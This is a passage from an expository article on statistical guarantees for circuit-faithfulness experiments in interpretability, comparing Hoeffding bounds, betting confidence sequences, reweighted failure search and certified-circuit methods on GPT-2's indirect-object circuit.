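n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

For a half-width of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence, this gives 3.689/0.005 = 737.8, rounded up to 738 items. The bound uses only the range of the scores, so it holds for any distribution between 0 and 1 and at any sample size. The ordinary formula gives 385 items if the standard deviation is 0.5, the largest possible, and only 16 if it is 0.1, but it relies on a normal approximation.

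The 738 items still allow only one look. Asiaee's simplest confidence sequence divides the 5 per cent error rate among all possible sample sizes, giving size n a share of

δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

These shares add up to δ. The half-width at size n is then √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)), which is 0.26 after 100 items and 0.13 after 500. After 738 items, δₙ is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ and the half-width is 0.109, more than twice the fixed-n value. The half-width reaches 0.05 after 4,172 items.

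### Betting against each possible mean

Most of that cost comes from ignoring how consistent the scores are. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed a method that takes this into account. For every candidate mean m, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the true mean is different. After each score B, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

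1 + λ(B − m)

where λ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before seeing the score. A positive λ bets that the mean is higher than m.

If m is the true mean, the gambler can't expect to gain. Suppose the scores are 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and the gambler bets λ = 0.5 against m = 0.9. Each score of 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and each score of 0 multiplies it by 0.55, so the expected factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The 95 per cent interval therefore excludes every m whose gambler has reached 20, and it remains valid however often the experimenter checks the results.

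If the true mean is higher than m, the wealth can grow quickly. If every score is 0.972 and the gambler bets 0.5 against m = 0.90, each item multiplies the wealth by 1.036, and the wealth passes 20 after 85 items. In practice the gambler starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it as scores arrive, so reaching 20 takes somewhat longer.

Asiaee reports that betting cut the number of items by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with the Hoeffding sequence. For instance, showing that one compressed digit network agreed with the original at least 90 per cent of the time took 64 items with betting and 1,141 with Hoeffding. Much of the saving comes from replacing a very conservative bound rather than an ordinary fixed-n interval.

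Asiaee also limits the bets to between −0.5 and 0.5. With this limit, ruling out a mean of 0.90 takes at least 62 items even if every score is 1, and ruling out 0.95 takes at least 122. Allowing the largest bet that keeps the wealth from going negative would lower the 62 to 29.

Asiaee tested the method under repeated looking by running 500 simulated experiments and checking the results after every ten items. The 95 per cent betting intervals contained the true value 96.6 per cent of the time and the Hoeffding intervals every time. The test didn't include ordinary intervals for comparison.

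### Results for the indirect-object circuit

Asiaee applied both methods to the indirect-object task (IOI) in GPT-2 small, using circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads. The experiment patches the heads' clean activations into the corrupted run and measures the recovery of the logit difference. Recoveries below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1. The last three columns give the number of prompts needed for the lower end of the interval to reach the target.

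| Circuit | Mean recovery | 0.90, betting | 0.95, betting | 0.90, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | 840 | Over 2,000 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 | Over 2,000 |
| 9 heads | 0.970 | 104 | 413 | 1,973 |
| 11 heads | 0.971 | 104 | 369 | 1,954 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 357 | 1,875 |

About 100 prompts are enough to tell whether recovery exceeds 0.90 for any of the circuits. The number needed rises steeply as the target approaches the true mean. The 7-head circuit's mean recovery is only 0.009 above 0.95, so showing that it exceeds 0.95 takes 13 times as many prompts as showing that it exceeds 0.90.

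The table gives little support for ranking the circuits. After 2,000 prompts, the Hoeffding intervals extend about 0.070 in each direction, and all five overlap. The betting intervals extend only about 0.005 and barely separate the 7-head circuit from the 13-head one. The estimates for 9, 11 and 13 heads differ by at most 0.002, so there is no good evidence that the last four heads improve recovery. A paired comparison on the same prompts could be more precise, but Asiaee reports one only for the digit network.

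In that comparison, the conclusion depends on the choice of interval. One compression method merged units using learned formulas, and another removed units at random. The first method's disagreement rate was 0.033 lower. The Hoeffding interval extends 0.067 in each direction and includes zero. It is this wide partly because a difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1, which doubles the interval's width. The betting interval, computed from the same data, extends only 0.016 in each direction and excludes zero, so it supports a difference between the methods.

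Choosing the best of several circuits also requires a correction. For five circuits, the Bonferroni correction raises the required wealth from 20 to 100. In the simplified example above, reaching 100 takes 131 items instead of 85.

Screening hundreds of components takes fewer runs if the experimenter can stop testing each one as soon as its result is clear. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) tested this idea on language-model leaderboards by deciding whether each model belonged in the top three. In simulation, stopping each model separately used 22 per cent of the full evaluation, compared with 84 per cent when all models had to stop together. The same approach could save many runs in a circuit search because most edges are far from the cut-off, though edges close to it would still need many.

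The three heads with high recovery are name movers, which copy the answer to the output. Their clean activations already contain the results of earlier computation, so high recovery doesn't mean that these heads perform most of the computation. A narrower interval wouldn't show whether a head finds the answer or passes it on. Asiaee notes more generally that the method estimates a chosen quantity but doesn't establish that the quantity captures the right mechanism.

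### Searching for failures

After seeing a few failures, a researcher may want to concentrate on similar cases. A plain average would then give the failures too much weight. Asiaee corrects for this by mixing the declared distribution of interventions, Π, with a second distribution that favours likely failures:

q = (1 − α) × Π + α × failure distribution

Each score then receives the weight Π/q, the intervention's declared probability divided by its actual one. The weight can never exceed 1/(1 − α).

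Suppose recovery is 1.0 on common interventions, which make up 90 per cent of the declared distribution, and 0.5 on rare ones. The true mean is 0.95. If a fraction α = 0.3 of the sample is drawn from the failure distribution, and that distribution contains only rare interventions, their share of the sample rises from 10 to 37 per cent and the plain average falls to 0.815. Weighting common interventions by 0.9/0.63 = 1.43 and rare ones by 0.1/0.37 = 0.27 restores the average to 0.95.

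In Asiaee's experiments, this saved no items in the typical run. The table shows the median number of items over five runs on the digit network.

| Sampling method | To show fidelity is below 0.70 | To show fidelity is at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared distribution | 88 | 1,217 |
| Fixed focus on influential units | 201 | 1,708 |
| Focus updated from past failures | 118 | 3,800 |

Asiaee describes the updated focus as competitive for finding failures, since it beat ordinary sampling in three of the five runs. Five runs are too few to settle this, but focused sampling clearly isn't a reliable way to shorten the experiment. Its main advantage is collecting more failures to study while keeping the average valid.

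The correction also applies only to interventions. Asiaee's theorem requires the prompts to remain independent draws from the declared distribution. When the circuit is a fixed set of heads, as in the IOI experiment, there is only one intervention, so the experimenter has to search for failures among prompts. The same weighting would work for prompts if the experimenter knew the probability of drawing each one. Otherwise, prompts found by searching belong in a separate list of examples.

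A circuit that is changed after its failures are seen becomes a new target. Testing it requires a new sequence that starts with fresh prompts and a wealth of 1.

### Independent draws and clipped scores

The betting method assumes that the expected next score is the same whatever the previous scores were. Prompts that arrive grouped by template can violate this assumption. Suppose recovery is 1.0 in one template and 0.8 in another, and each supplies half of the prompts, so the true mean is 0.9. If all the prompts from the first template come first, a bet of 0.5 against a mean of 0.9 reaches a wealth of 20 after 62 prompts, and the interval excludes the true mean.

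Choosing a template at random for each prompt solves the problem, but the result covers only those two templates. For a claim about new templates, the template has to be the independent unit. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how models read financial charts, recommends betting on the average score of each independent block of items. With Asiaee's limit on the bets, showing a recovery above 0.90 would then take at least 62 templates, even if the circuit scored 1.0 on every one.

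Clipping each prompt's recovery to the range from 0 to 100 per cent changes the quantity that the interval describes. If recovery is 160 per cent on half of the prompts and 40 per cent on the rest, clipping lowers the mean from 100 to 70 per cent. If recovery is 100 per cent on nine prompts out of ten and −300 per cent on the tenth, clipping raises the mean from 60 to 90 per cent.

Clipping also hides reversed effects, because a patch that pushes the output strongly towards the wrong name gets the same score as one that does nothing. A high clipped mean limits how common these reversals can be, since at most 2.8 per cent of the prompts can score 0 when the mean is 0.972, but it does not show how large they are. It is even less informative about overshooting, since a circuit that recovered 300 per cent on every prompt would score 1.0. Overshooting is a realistic concern for IOI, where Miller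 and colleagues found median recoveries well above 100 per cent under some ablation methods.

Asiaee argues that extreme values often come from interventions that put the model in an unnatural state, so clipping them can be acceptable. Clipping also prevents prompts with tiny denominators from dominating the average. But the experimenter should report the share of prompts with values below 0 and the share with values above 1. Both shares are averages of yes-or-no scores, so the same methods give intervals for them. Clipping to a range of −1 to 2 instead would preserve more of the variation, but the fixed-n Hoeffding calculation would require about 6,640 prompts instead of 738.

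### Guarantees about stability and random circuits

Asiaee's interval concerns one fixed circuit and a population of prompts. *Certified Circuits* instead addresses whether the search would select the same edges if some prompts changed. The earlier *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests a fixed circuit against both the full model and random circuits.

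| Method | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|
| Asiaee's lower bound | With 95% confidence, the mean clipped score exceeds the target on the declared prompts and interventions, whenever the experimenter stops |
| *Certified Circuits* | With 99.9% confidence, changing up to r prompts in the dataset can't reverse the majority vote on any certified edge |
| Shi and colleagues, random circuits | With 95% confidence, the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a stated kind, on the prompts used |
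| Shi and colleagues, equivalence | The test found no clear difference between how often the circuit and the model outperform each other |

For each language task, *Certified Circuits* starts with 100 prompts and runs the search 1,000 times, deleting prompts at random each time. The method keeps an edge if the share of runs selecting it is reliably above a threshold τ, and excludes the edge if the share of runs rejecting it is reliably above τ. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the edge out of the final circuit. For IOI, the deletion probability is 0.95 and τ is 0.90, so each search uses about five prompts.

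The guarantee comes from runs in which all the changed prompts happen to be deleted. If someone changes nine prompts, a random subset omits all nine with probability 0.95⁹ = 0.63. The search gives the same result as before on these subsets, so the changes can affect at most 37 per cent of runs. An edge with more than 90 per cent of the votes therefore keeps at least 53 per cent. With ten changes, it could lose its majority. For a deletion probability p, the largest number of changes is

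r = ln(1.5 − τ)/ln p, rounded down

The proof in *Certified Circuits* establishes only that the majority for keeping or excluding an edge stays the same, although the theorem is stated for the decision itself. An edge that dropped from 90 to 53 per cent would keep its majority but fall below τ, so the method would abstain and remove it from the circuit. The guarantee rules out a switch from keeping an edge to excluding it, but the circuit can still change. It also doesn't cover a fresh sample, which would replace all 100 prompts.

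The guarantee for Greater-Than, one of the larger ones, covers 50 changes and uses a deletion probability of 0.99. With 100 prompts, about 37 per cent of the subsets would be empty. Unless the method replaced these subsets, an edge could get 90 per cent of the votes only if the search also selected it with no prompts. *Certified Circuits* doesn't explain how it handles empty subsets, and replacing them would change the deletion probabilities that the proof relies on.

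On IOI, a certified circuit with 12.9 per cent of the edges gave the right answer on all 100 test prompts, while the standard EAP-IG search needed 30 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its published result is the one that did best on the test prompts out of nine combinations of τ and deletion probability.

Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits, including the hand-built IOI circuit. They compared the IOI circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits at each of several sizes. At a 5 per cent error rate, a circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100 to show that it beats 90 per cent of all random circuits of that size. The IOI circuit passed even against random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. This is good evidence that the circuit isn't an arbitrary selection, but the test treats each circuit's average faithfulness on the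 prompts as exact.

The IOI circuit failed all three of the stricter tests. It outperformed the full model on only 24 per cent of prompts, whereas equivalence would require close to half. Knocking it out left some information about the task in the rest of the model. It also contained unnecessary edges, and removing about 20 per cent of them had little effect on faithfulness.

A circuit passes the first two of these tests unless there is enough evidence of a problem, so a small sample makes passing easier. The equivalence test allows the true share of prompts on which the circuit outperforms the model to lie between 40 and 60 per cent. A circuit with a true share of 24 per cent would pass about 73 per cent of the time with ten prompts, but about 4 per cent of the time with 100. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss real differences. Reporting a confidence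 interval would make the effect of sample size visible. If a circuit outperformed the model on 24 of 100 prompts, the 95 per cent Wilson interval would run from 17 to 33 per cent, entirely below the equivalence range.
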